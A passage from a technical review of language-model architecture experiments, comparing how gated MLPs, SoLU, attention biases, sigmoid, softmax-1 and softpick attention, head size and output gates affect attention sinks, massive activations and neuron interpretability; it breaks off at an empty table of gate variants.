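The gated model predicts text better in every pair, but the gate has no consistent effect on sinks. It lowers the sink ratio by 3.0 percentage points with ReLU, raises it by 3.1 with GeLU and hardly changes it with Swish. The sink ratio averages 16.5% across the three plain models and 16.6% across the three gated ones.

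Gu and colleagues don't state the hidden size of their plain MLPs, so the plain models may be smaller than the gated ones. The runs still show that sinks can form without a gate, because sinks appear in the plain models whatever their size. But the small differences in sink ratio are harder to interpret, because the effects of the gate and of model size could cancel each other out.

These runs test only half of the prediction, because Gu and colleagues report the sink ratio and the loss for each activation function, but not the size of the activations.

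### Four designs at 7B parameters

Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured both phenomena. They trained one variant with plain GeLU MLPs, one that replaced each MLP with a single linear layer (one weight matrix and no nonlinear function), and one that replaced the MLPs with additional attention layers.

| Block | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU MLP (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
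| GeLU MLP | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

The GeLU model refutes the prediction. Its MLP has no gate, yet its largest activation is 3,369, only 12% below the baseline's. Changes to the training recipe alone caused much larger differences. The two models also predict text equally well. Sun, Canziani and colleagues don't give the hidden size of the GeLU MLP, but the result contradicts the prediction whatever that size is.

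A plain MLP can produce a value as large as 3,369 if many hidden units write to the same output channel. After RMSNorm, a token's vector in this model has a length of 64. Suppose a hidden unit has input weights of length 1 that point along this vector, and an output weight of 1. A plain unit then contributes about 64 to its output channel, because GeLU barely changes large positive inputs. Reaching 3,369 would take about 53 such units, out of more than ten thousand in an MLP of the usual size for this model. A gated unit would contribute about 4,096 on its own, because it multiplies two such projections.

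However, the gated unit is more selective. For a token whose vector is at 60 degrees to the weights, its output falls to a quarter of the maximum, while the plain unit's falls to half. The gate makes it easier to give one token an extreme value and leave the others alone, but a plain MLP can also do this by combining units.

The GeLU model also has about 710 sink heads, compared with 471 in the baseline. Its sink ratio of 69.3% is higher than in any run that changed only the optimizer settings or the number of training tokens, so the effect may be real. But in the small models, replacing SwiGLU with GeLU lowered the ratio from 18.18% to 14.76%. Each design has only one run at each size, so the reversal could come from model size, training data or chance.

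### Growth over many layers

The activations in the linear and attention-only models are less than a fifth as large as the baseline's. Their worse predictions don't seem to be the reason, since a 7B run that computed the loss only on the first 256 positions had a perplexity of 12.4 and still had a largest activation of 5,411.

The linear model is not well matched to the baseline, though. Each 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 17 million weights, whereas the MLP it replaces has 135 million. Unless Sun, Canziani and colleagues added parameters elsewhere, the linear model has about 2.7 billion parameters excluding embeddings, and the baseline has 6.5 billion. Its high perplexity could come from its smaller size, the missing nonlinear function or both.

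To explain the smaller activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that SwiGLU and GeLU MLPs create an extreme value in a single step, while linear and attention blocks build it up gradually over many layers. They show no layer-by-layer measurements for these variants, so this is an interpretation of the final sizes.

It is at least arithmetically plausible that the activation builds up gradually, since a linear model with 64 blocks would reach 688 if each block added about 11 to the same channel. Once that channel dominates the first token's vector, normalization gives every later block nearly the same input, so training can fit each block to add a little more. The attention-only model can work the same way, because an attention block acts on the first token as a fixed matrix.

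Smaller activations can still support sinks. Suppose one channel has a value of 637 and the other 4,095 have values of about 1. The large channel then accounts for 99% of the vector's squared length after normalization, so the first token's key is almost constant. This may be why the attention-only model has the highest sink ratio of the four despite having the smallest activations. However, its ratio is hard to compare with the others because it has additional heads.

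Whether these two models have massive activations depends on the definition. Their largest activations exceed 100, but without the median activation we can't check the usual requirement of about 1,000 times the median. Sun, Canziani and colleagues count 688 and 637 as massive activations that still emerge, yet they describe a value of 520 in a model with extra normalization as successful suppression. The runs show that activations can reach the thousands without a gate and the hundreds without an MLP. They don't show whether activations can reach the thousands without a nonlinear MLP.

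### A traced mechanism as a cause

Researchers traced massive activations in trained Llama models and found that an early gated MLP produces them in Llama 2 7B. The GeLU run is compatible with this finding, because it shows what training produces when a gated MLP was never available. A gated MLP can therefore cause massive activations in one model without being necessary for them in general. Similarly, GPT-2 relies partly on its MLP blocks to form sinks, but the 7B model trained without MLPs has a higher sink ratio than its baseline.

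Which kind of evidence is more useful depends on the purpose. An engineer quantizing an existing Llama model needs to know that the extreme values come from one early MLP. Removing the gate from a new model would help little, since the GeLU model's activations are almost as large. The MLP design seems to affect how large the activations become and how many layers they take to grow, but they probably grow because of something all four 7B models share, such as pre-norm or softmax attention.

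### Softmax linear units

Researchers have also changed the MLP to investigate another finding, that most neurons in language models are hard to interpret. A neuron here is one hidden unit of an MLP. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, with some interference between features.

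Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested whether a different activation function makes neurons easier to interpret. Working at Anthropic, they replaced GeLU, which is close to $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$, with a function they called SoLU:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

GeLU treats each neuron separately, but the softmax in SoLU scales each neuron down according to how active the others in its layer are. SoLU turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a single strong neuron keeps most of its activation. It turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so a feature spread over four neurons shrinks to a quarter. Training should therefore tend to place features on single neurons.

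SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU removed this loss in performance. Elhage and colleagues then trained SoLU models and GeLU baselines with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. At every size, the SoLU model performed like a baseline between 5% smaller and 5% larger. They trained both with the baseline's settings, without tuning them for SoLU, so the comparison if anything favours the baseline.

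To measure interpretability, three of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model at five sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They typically spent one or two minutes per neuron, looking at 20 text snippets in which it was strongly active. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of the baseline neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons passed. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons tested per model, the gap at 64 layers is about five neurons and could be due to chance. The larger gap appeared at all four smaller sizes. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognize in two minutes.

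The swap changed the activation function and also added an extra LayerNorm. A 16-layer control model kept GeLU but included the extra LayerNorm. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the other two models, so the normalization alone may account for part of the gain. The sample of 60 neurons is too small to show how large that part is.

### Features that the ratings miss

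The extra LayerNorm may also have let the models hide features from the raters. The softmax denominator divides every neuron's activation by the same number, and LayerNorm cancels any such common factor:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x \odot e^{x})$$

For example, SoLU turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), which LayerNorm turns into (1, 1, −1, −1). The input (4, 4, 0, 0) gives the same final vector. A feature spread over two neurons can therefore look faint in the activations the raters saw, which were taken after SoLU but before LayerNorm, and still reach the next matrix at full strength.

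Elhage and colleagues raise this problem and describe SoLU as a "double-edged sword". They examined about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. This check was informal and covered only one neuron, but it fits their suspicion that features not aligned with neurons pass through as small activations. SoLU models also lose performance without LayerNorm and regain it with LayerNorm, which fits the superposition hypothesis, although they call this evidence circumstantial.

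After publication, they added a more basic objection to the ratings. Strong activations show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it is strongly active, and a neuron that responds to one thing at high activations can respond to many at lower ones. They now think the measure is probably a poor guide for choosing architectures.

### Gated and plain neurons in 2026

Much interpretability research has since moved from neurons to learned dictionaries of features, such as transcoders, which are sparse replacements for MLPs, trained to imitate their output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines the neurons of gated MLPs, keeping only the strongest activations, about 50 at a time. Individual neurons were polysemantic over a broad range of activations, but their top activations could be as monosemantic as those of transcoder features. This supports the later objection to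 the SoLU ratings, because a test based on top activations would have missed the polysemanticity.

The study also separates each gated neuron's positive activations from its negative ones. If $a$ and $b$ are the neuron's two projections of the input, and the nonlinear function barely changes $a$, the activation is close to their product:

$$ab = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2\right]$$

A gated neuron's activation is strongly positive when the input lies along the sum of its two input weight vectors and strongly negative when the input lies along their difference. The neuron can therefore represent one feature with positive activations and another with negative ones, which would make it look polysemantic to anyone who ignored the sign.

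Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) compared plain and gated MLPs directly in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, using small networks instead of language models. Each network had one layer of 4,096 neurons and learned to predict a number from 60 inputs. The data came from 25 clusters, and the number depended on a different input in each cluster. The clusters were known in advance, so the measures didn't depend on human judgement.

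They counted a neuron as specialized if its weights pointed almost entirely along the directions that matter for one cluster. For a gated neuron, both weight vectors had to do so for the same cluster. Below, a specialized neuron counts as monosemantic if more than half of its activation energy came from that cluster. Activation energy is the neuron's mean squared activation summed over the clusters. The last column is the product of the two percentages before it.

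| MLP | Active neurons | Specialized, of active | Monosemantic, of specialized | Both, of active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 65.7% | 10% |
| GeLU | 431 | 77.7% | 45.7% | 36% |
| ReGLU (gated) | 406 | 44.3% | 95.6% | 42% |
| SwiGLU (gated) | 249 | 57.7% | 71.8% | 41% |

Adding a gate to ReLU raised both percentages by far more than they varied across three random seeds. SwiGLU's gain over GeLU is less clear. A smaller share of its neurons specialized, but a larger share of those were monosemantic, so the shares of all neurons that were both specialized and monosemantic are close.

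The measure may favour gated neurons. If an input from one cluster makes a projection three times as large as an input from another, a ReLU neuron's squared activation is 9 times as large, while a gated neuron's is 81 times as large if both its projections triple. The gated neuron then gets a higher score even though its weights distinguish the clusters no better. The gated networks also have the same number of neurons as the plain ones and therefore almost twice as many weights.

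These results come from data with cleanly separated clusters, where each neuron has an obvious feature to learn. It is still uncertain whether gates make neurons easier to interpret in language models. To test this, researchers could train language models with plain and gated MLPs of equal size and rate how interpretable their neurons are at both weak and strong activations.

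## Runs that add attention biases or replace softmax

All the variants with a different position encoding or MLP kept softmax attention, whose weights must add up to one. When no token is relevant to a head, the head must still put its weight somewhere, and the first token is a harmless place because its value vector is small. If this explains attention sinks, the first token should stop being a sink when heads have another harmless place for that weight, and no sink should form if the weights no longer have to add up to one.

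### Another place for the surplus

A sink token is a learned vector placed before every training text. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), Xiao and colleagues trained two 160M-parameter models under identical conditions, one with a sink token and one without. The sink token harmed neither convergence nor benchmark results. They designed it for streaming, where a model reads a very long text but keeps only the recent tokens and a few initial ones in memory. The ordinary model needed several initial tokens to keep its predictions stable, while the model trained with a sink token needed only that one.

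Gu and colleagues compared a sink token with vectors added directly to each attention head. A key bias $k_*$ competes for attention as if it were one more token, and it comes with a value $v_*$. If $s_{ij}$ is the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $s_{i*} = q_i k_*^\top/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ is its score for the bias, the head's output is

$$o_i = \frac{e^{s_{i*}}\,v_* + \sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}\,v_j}{e^{s_{i*}} + \sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

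One variant learns both vectors, and another learns only the key and fixes the value at zero. The variant with a value bias alone has no extra key, and adds a learned vector to the ordinary output:

$$o_i = v_* + \sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j}\,v_j$$

| Addition | Sink on the addition | Sink on token 1 | Loss | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 18.18% | 3.73 | Yes |
| Sink token | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 | Yes, on the sink token |
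| Key and value biases | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 | No |
| Key bias with zero value | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 | No |
| Value bias alone | – | 17.53% | 3.73 | Yes |

All five models predict text about equally well. Whenever a model has an extra key, the sink moves from the first token to that key. The value bias alone lowers the sink ratio by the equivalent of about half a head, which is well within the noise.

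The value-bias run also bears on the explanation that sinks act as a hidden bias term. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the tokens with massive activations contribute nearly the same vector to every token's attention output, and concluded that the model uses these tokens as a bias. If heads used sinks only to add a constant vector, the value bias would have removed the need for them. A fixed vector can't reproduce a contribution that varies with attention weight, as a sink's can, but the zero-value key bias contributes nothing and still takes over as the sink.

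About 59 of the 80 heads have a sink on the key bias, compared with 14 or 15 heads with a sink on the first token in the baseline. The sink token's ratio is almost the same as the 74.11% in the run that put one fixed token first in every chunk, and adding a sink token is practically the same change. A constant key from the start of training probably explains both.

The key bias can be very simple. When Gu and colleagues let training adjust only one of its 96 entries and held the others at zero, 32% of heads still had a sink on the bias. Sharing one key bias with a zero value among all the heads in a layer lowered the share of heads with a sink on it only from 73% to 68%. Sharing both a key and a value lowered that share from 73% to 57%, and 12% of heads again had a sink on the first token.

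### The key bias as a term in the denominator

With $v_* = 0$, the bias drops out of the numerator of the head's output and remains only in the denominator:

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}\,v_j}{e^{s_{i*}} + \sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}} = (1 - A_{i,*})\sum_{j \le i} \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}}\,v_j$$

Here $A_{i,*}$ is the attention weight on the bias. The sum on the right is the output of ordinary softmax attention, so the bias leaves the relative weights of the tokens unchanged and only scales down the total. If the bias takes 90% of the attention, the head's output shrinks to a tenth of that sum.

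If the key is zero as well, every query gives it a score of 0, and $e^0 = 1$. The result is the "softmax off by one" that Evan Miller proposed in a 2023 blog post, which Kaul and colleagues call softmax-1:

$$\text{softmax-1}(s)_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_{j'} e^{s_{j'}}}$$

Softmax-1 adds no parameters, but it gives a head less control than a learned key bias does. To bring the total weight on 64 equally scored tokens below 5%, the head must score each of them below about −7.1. With 4,096 tokens, each score must be below about −11.3. A head with a learned key bias can instead give the bias a high score for the queries where the tokens should get little weight.

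### What happens when the bias has a large value

The explanation requires the sink to be harmless as well as available. To test this, Gu and colleagues fixed the value vector of the key bias at different lengths. In one set of runs the vector had a single nonzero entry, and in the other all 96 entries had equal magnitude.

| Length of the value | Bias, single entry | Token 1, single entry | Bias, spread | Token 1, spread |
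|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.34% | 0.00% | 73.34% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 70.03% | 0.06% | 69.74% | 2.15% |
| 5 | 44.43% | 3.71% | 27.99% | 5.93% |
| 20 | 1.51% | 25.88% | 0.00% | 11.21% |

As the bias's value vector gets longer, the heads stop attending to the bias and sinks return to the first token. The loss stays between 3.71 and 3.73. A head that gave 70% of its attention to a bias with a value vector of length 20 would add a vector of length 14 to its output, whether or not that helped.

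In principle, a head could neutralize the single-entry value by setting one row of its output matrix to zero, losing one of its 96 dimensions. Evidently, training either didn't reach that solution or reached a new sink more easily.

Massive activations also return when the fixed value grows, which fits the pattern across the bias variants. A learned key bias supplies a suitable key in every head of every layer, so the model doesn't have to make one. A sink token enters only at the first layer, so the model has to carry something distinctive, such as a massive activation, through the residual stream to give that token a suitable key in later layers.

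Sun, Chen and colleagues got a consistent result when they trained three GPT-2 models: a standard one, one with a sink token and one with learned key and value biases. All three performed equally well, but the model with the biases was the only one without massive activations. Its largest activations grew gradually from layer to layer instead of jumping.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found a less consistent effect. Key and value biases reduced massive activations in their 124M GPT-2 but not in their 1B Llama model. Both models had a start token before every document, which provides a ready-made constant token, so that can't be the whole reason for the difference. The Llama design alone can't be the reason either, since the 60M models of Gu and colleagues share it. Size, longer training or some interaction between them could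 explain the failure.

### Attention without the sum-to-one rule

The bias runs still use softmax over the tokens and the bias together. To remove the rule itself, Gu and colleagues wrote attention in a more general form, with a function $f$ that turns a score into an unscaled weight and a divisor $Z_i$:

$$o_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j \le i} f(s_{ij})\,v_j$$

In softmax, $f$ is the exponential and $Z_i$ is the sum of the unscaled weights. Setting $Z_i = 1$ removes the normalization, so each token's weight depends only on its own score. Without normalization, the exponential tends to explode, so Gu and colleagues used other functions. These include the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which stays between 0 and 1, and ELU plus one, which equals $s + 1$ for positive scores and $e^s$ for negative ones. Linear attention uses the score itself. In some runs, they passed the queries and keys through ELU plus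 one or a small MLP before multiplying them. An asterisk marks ratios computed with a substitute for attention weights.

| Unscaled weight | Divisor | Sink ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | Sum | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Sum | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | None | 0.44%* | 3.70 |
| ELU plus one | Sum | Training failed | – |
| ELU plus one | None | 0.80%* | 3.69 |
| ELU plus one on queries and keys | Sum | 53.65%* | 4.19 |
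| ELU plus one on queries and keys | None | Training failed | – |
| Linear | Sum, at least 1 | Training failed | – |
| Linear | None | 0.00%* | 3.99 |
| MLP on queries and keys | Sum, at least 1 | 0.19%* | 3.85 |
| MLP on queries and keys | None | 0.74%* | 3.91 |

The two sigmoid models are the most informative comparison because they differ only in whether they divide the attention scores by their sum. Both predict text about as well as the baseline, but the normalized model has sinks in 30% of its heads, compared with fewer than 1% in the unnormalized model. The normalized model also shows that sinks can form without softmax's exponential.

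The other pairs in the table are less useful. In both ELU pairs and the linear pair, one model failed to train. Both MLP models trained, but neither has sinks, and their perplexities are 13% to 20% above the baseline's. The MLP scores can be negative, so large positive and negative weights can cancel, and a head can output almost zero even with a divisor. Gu and colleagues conclude that sinks depend at least partly on weights being non-negative and adding up to one. The linear and MLP runs support this only weakly, given their losses.

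The sum doesn't have to be exactly one. Gu and colleagues also tried the divisor

$$Z_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} f(s_{ij})^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

which makes the $p$-th powers of the weights add up to one. Sigmoid models with this divisor still had strong massive activations. Softmax models diverged when $p$ was 2, 3 or 4, but trained when it was 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, and their massive activations were then somewhat smaller. With $p = 1/2$, 64 equal weights are each 1/4,096 and add up to only 1/64, so a head can almost switch itself off by spreading its attention evenly. This suggests that sinks and massive activations arise when a head can't easily reduce its total output.

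### Other training settings and a larger pair

Gu and colleagues trained the unnormalized sigmoid model with six combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and it had no sinks in any of them. The softmax models in the table use the same settings, but Gu and colleagues report no softmax result for the highest learning rate.

| Learning rate | Weight decay | Softmax sink ratio | Sigmoid sink ratio | Sigmoid loss |
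|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0 | 15.20% | 0.64% | 3.77 |
| 0.0004 | 0.1 | 18.18% | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| 0.0004 | 0.5 | 41.08% | 0.18% | 3.76 |
| 0.0004 | 1.0 | 37.71% | 0.30% | 4.06 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | – | 0.81% | 3.68 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 2.90% | 0.36% | 4.08 |

All of the sigmoid models average less than one sink head. Strong weight decay more than doubles the ratio in the softmax models but has no such effect in the sigmoid models. The sigmoid model trained with the highest learning rate has the lowest loss of the sigmoid models, and it has no sinks.

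The result also holds for two models with 1 billion parameters. The softmax model had a sink ratio of 45.11% and a loss of 3.07, while the unnormalized sigmoid model had a sink ratio of 2.46% and a loss of 3.10, which means its perplexity was about 3% higher. When Gu and colleagues trained both models further on about 200,000 chat examples, their training losses and gradient sizes behaved similarly, so the lack of sinks caused no obvious instability.

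### Proxy scores

A possible objection is that the sink ratio assumes weights that add up to one. Unnormalized sigmoid weights for 64 tokens can add up to anything between 0 and 64. To compute a ratio anyway, Gu and colleagues use proxy attention scores, which divide each weight by the sum after the fact:

$$\tilde A_{i,j} = \frac{f(s_{ij})}{\sum_{j' \le i} f(s_{ij'})}$$

For functions that can be negative, they use absolute values. The model never uses these shares, and they can mislead. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 produce the same proxy scores as weights of 0.008 and 0.002, although a head with the smaller weights is nearly off. A sigmoid head could also give the first token a weight of 1 in every text and not count as a sink head. For example, if it gave every other token a weight of 1/8, the first token's average share over a 64-token sequence would be 0.28, just below the threshold.

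Gu and colleagues also checked for massive activations, which can be measured without attention weights, by comparing the length of the first token's vector in the residual stream with the average length of the others. They found none in the unnormalized sigmoid models, including the one with 1 billion parameters. They report in their conference slides that restoring the normalization brings back both sinks and massive activations.

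The lack of massive activations in the sigmoid models is good evidence that the proxy scores haven't missed the usual kind of sink. It isn't conclusive, because the key-bias models have sinks without massive activations. But a learned key in every head makes that possible, and the sigmoid models have no such key. Measuring the raw sigmoid weights on the first token would be a more direct test.

### Later runs with sigmoid and off-by-one attention

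Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, studied how to train sigmoid attention well. Early in training most scores are near 0, where the sigmoid is 1/2. Over a text of 4,096 tokens the weights then add up to about 2,048, and the attention output is far too large. Their remedy is to subtract $\ln n$ from each score, where $n$ is the length of the text:

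$$\text{sigmoid}(s - \ln n) = \frac{e^s}{e^s + n}$$

With this offset, a token with a score of 0 gets a weight of about $1/n$, so the weights add up to about 1 at the start of training, though their sum can change later. Ramapuram and colleagues report that sigmoid attention with such corrections matches softmax in language, vision and speech tasks. Gu and colleagues' formula has no such offset, which might explain why their 1B sigmoid model was slightly worse.

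For a single token, softmax-1 gives $e^s/(1+e^s)$, which is the sigmoid. With more tokens, each token's weight still depends on the other tokens' scores, but the weights can sum to less than one. Kaul and colleagues trained pairs of 130M models, one with softmax-1 and one without. Scaling all the weights by the same factor doesn't change which token gets the most attention, so their measure of the first token's dominance can be used on both models without a proxy.

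| | GPT-2, softmax | GPT-2, softmax-1 | Llama 2, softmax | Llama 2, softmax-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 22.9 | 22.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| First token most attended | 52.7% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| Largest activation at token 1 | 7,018 | 1,134 | 4,623 | 1,340 |
| Largest activation at other tokens | 1,015 | 967 | 1,627 | 1,230 |

The activations in the table are averages over layers. Softmax-1 nearly removes the first token's dominance and reduces that token's largest activations to about the level of the other tokens. It has much less effect on the large activations elsewhere. Kaul and colleagues attribute those activations to the optimizer.

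### Rectified softmax

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, replaced softmax with a function that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero:

$$\text{softpick}(s)_j = \frac{\max(e^{s_j} - 1,\, 0)}{\sum_{j'} |e^{s_{j'}} - 1|}$$

A token with a negative score gets no weight but still enlarges the denominator. For example, two tokens with scores of 1 and −1 get weights of 0.73 and 0. If both scores are negative, both weights are 0 and the head outputs a zero vector.

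Zuhri and colleagues first trained several variants of a 340M Llama-style model for 10,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens:

| Attention | Sink ratio | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.89% | 6,453 | 271 |
| Softmax-1 | 16.36% | 574 | 84 |
| Learned term in the denominator | 8.78% | 1,800 | 107 |
| Rectified-only softmax | 25.60% | 11,055 | 312 |
| Softpick | 0.00% | 282 | 59 |

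OpenAI's gpt-oss models use the learned term, which replaces the 1 in softmax-1. Rectified-only softmax gives zero weight to tokens with negative scores but makes the remaining weights add up to one. It keeps most of the sinks and has the largest activations, so being able to give some tokens zero weight isn't enough to remove sinks or massive activations.

Softmax-1 only halves the sink ratio in these runs, whereas Kaul and colleagues found that it nearly eliminated the first token's dominance. The two studies use different measures, and these runs are much shorter. Softmax-1 and softpick weights can add up to less than one, which makes the 0.3 threshold harder to reach, so the sink ratio probably understates the sinks that remain. The disagreement suggests that a fixed 1 in the denominator isn't always enough to remove sinks.

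In full training runs, softpick reduced the sink ratio from 63.41% to zero at 340M parameters and from 14.96% to zero at 1.8B. The two 340M models had nearly equal training losses, but at 1.8B the softpick model's loss was 0.12 higher, which makes its perplexity about 13% higher. Zuhri and colleagues suggest that softpick may give relevant tokens too little weight in long texts, or that too many heads stay inactive. At the end of training, 21% of the heads in the 1.8B softpick model and 9% in the 340M one produced almost no output for at least 95% of tokens.

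Removing those heads hardly affected the larger model, but it raised the smaller model's perplexity from 26.5 to 65.4. The smaller model evidently relies on heads that are off most of the time, and with softpick those heads can be off without an attention sink.

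## Runs that change head size, add gates or alter the keys

Softpick changes how a head turns scores into attention weights. Other matched runs keep softmax but change head size, gate the heads' output or alter the content of the keys. Researchers chose each change to test an explanation of how trained models work.

### Head size at 7B parameters

In trained Llama models, a sink forms in a head whose queries lie closer to the first token's nearly constant key than to the other keys. This arrangement has to fit within the head's dimensions, so if it needs many of them, smaller heads should have fewer sinks.

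Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained two sets of 7B models with different head sizes. They kept 32 heads per layer in one set. In the other, they adjusted the number of heads so that the number of heads times head size was always 4,096.

| Head size | Perplexity, 32 heads | Sink ratio, 32 heads | Heads at equal width | Perplexity, equal width | Sink ratio, equal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 512 | 10.7 | 11.0% |
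| 16 | 10.8 | 9.8% | 256 | 10.4 | 30.8% |
| 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 128 | 10.3 | 41.1% |
| 64 | 10.3 | 37.7% | 64 | 10.2 | 44.1% |
| 128 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 32 | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| 256 | – | – | 16 | 10.1 | 52.1% |

The equal-width models are better matched because their attention matrices stay the same size and are only split among more or fewer heads. A model with 32 heads of size 8 has 4.2 million weights in each attention block instead of 67 million, so it loses about 2 billion of its 6.5 billion parameters.

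The sink ratio rises with head size at every step in both sets. If head size had no effect, six runs would fall in this order once in 720 tries. However, most of the rise at equal width comes between sizes 8 and 32. Changing the optimizer settings or the number of training tokens also produced ratios from 20.9% to 63.3% in runs with a perplexity of 10.7 or better, and every value from size 16 upward lies within that range. The best-supported finding is therefore that very small heads have few sinks.

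A third set of runs varied the number of heads and kept their size at 128. The sink ratio was 37.1% with 8 heads per layer, 41.7% with 16 and 46.0% with 32. Two of these models have the same total width as models in the table but fewer, larger heads, and both have higher sink ratios. The ratio is 37.1% with 8 heads of size 128 against 27.9% with 32 heads of size 32, and 41.7% with 16 heads of size 128 against 37.7% with 32 heads of size 64. The perplexities in these comparisons differ by at most 0.1.

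These ratios are the share of heads that are sink heads, and the number of sink heads changes in the opposite direction. The model with 512 heads per layer has about 1,800 sink heads, while the one with 16 per layer has about 270. Because all heads in a model are the same size, the ratio still gives the fraction of the attention weights that belongs to sink heads.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain the trend geometrically. Queries have to point toward the sink's key and away from ordinary keys, but also give ordinary keys different scores when one matters. Suppose 63 ordinary keys pointed in random directions. In 8 dimensions, the one closest to the sink's key would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 with it, so a query aimed at the sink would give that token a high score too. In 128 dimensions, the closest would have a similarity of only about 0.2. Training could keep real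 keys away from the sink's key even in 8 dimensions, but those keys would then have less room to differ from one another.

Rotary encoding leaves even less room in a small head for a key that looks similar from every position. With the usual frequencies, a head of size 8 rotates four pairs of numbers, and two of those pairs turn through at least a full circle over 63 positions. Only the other two pairs can hold such a key.

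The sink's own key seems to need few dimensions. In Gu and colleagues' key-bias runs, 23% to 32% of heads had a sink on the bias when training could adjust only 1 to 16 of its 96 entries, and 69% did with 64 adjustable entries. The ordinary keys had all 96 dimensions in every run, so these results are compatible with the idea that small heads mainly lack dimensions for the other keys.

### No such trend at 60M parameters

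Gu and colleagues also varied the number of heads at equal width, but their small models show no trend.

| Heads per layer | Head size | Heads in the model | Sink heads | Sink ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (baseline) | 96 | 80 | 14.5 | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 4 | 192 | 40 | 4.3 | 10.68% | 3.74 |
| 2 | 384 | 20 | 2.6 | 12.95% | 3.76 |
| 1 | 768 | 10 | 2.0 | 19.50% | 3.78 |

The most likely reason is the range of head sizes. The smallest heads here have 96 dimensions, and the 7B results change little above 32. If a head needs a certain number of dimensions to form a sink, all of these heads may have enough.

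Models with larger heads also have fewer heads to count. With one head per layer, the model has only 10, so each head accounts for 10 percentage points of the ratio. If each head had a 15% chance of having a sink, independently of the others, the ratio would typically vary by about 4 points in a model with 80 heads and by 11 points in a model with 10. Heads in one model aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but variation of this size is enough to hide a modest trend.

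Model size could matter too. Larger heads improve perplexity in the 7B models but slightly worsen the loss of the small models. The small runs therefore neither support nor refute the geometric explanation. A 60M model with 96 heads of size 8 in each layer would be a better test.

In another variant, Gu and colleagues added the outputs of the eight heads instead of concatenating them, so all heads shared one output matrix. The sink ratio was 21.76%, so sinks don't require each head to have its own part of the output matrix.

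### A gate on the attention output

Head size affects whether a head has room for a sink. A gate can instead test what a head uses the sink for. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants of attention, and their most effective gate multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1:

$$o_i' = o_i \odot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x_i W_g)$$

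Here $o_i$ is the head's output for token $i$, $x_i$ is that token's normalized input to the block, and $W_g$ is a learned matrix. The gate can have one value for each channel of the head's output or a single value for the whole head. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, even though its attention weights still sum to one.

An attention sink can have nearly the same effect. Like a key bias with a zero value, a first token with a zero value vector only scales down the head's output, by the factor $1 - A_{i,1}$. With $s_{ij}$ as the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$, this factor is itself a sigmoid:

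$$1 - A_{i,1} = \frac{\sum_{j=2}^{i} e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i1}} + \sum_{j=2}^{i} e^{s_{ij}}} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\ln \sum_{j=2}^{i} e^{s_{ij}} - s_{i1}\Big)$$

Suppose the first token scores 5 and nine other tokens score 0. The factor is then 0.06, so the head is almost off. If one of the nine scores 6 instead, the factor rises to 0.73 and the head's output passes through. A sink therefore works like a gate that is separate for each head and depends on the text. If this is why heads have sinks, an explicit gate should replace the sinks only if it has both properties.

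Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested eight gates in their 7B models:

| What sets the gate | One gate per | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
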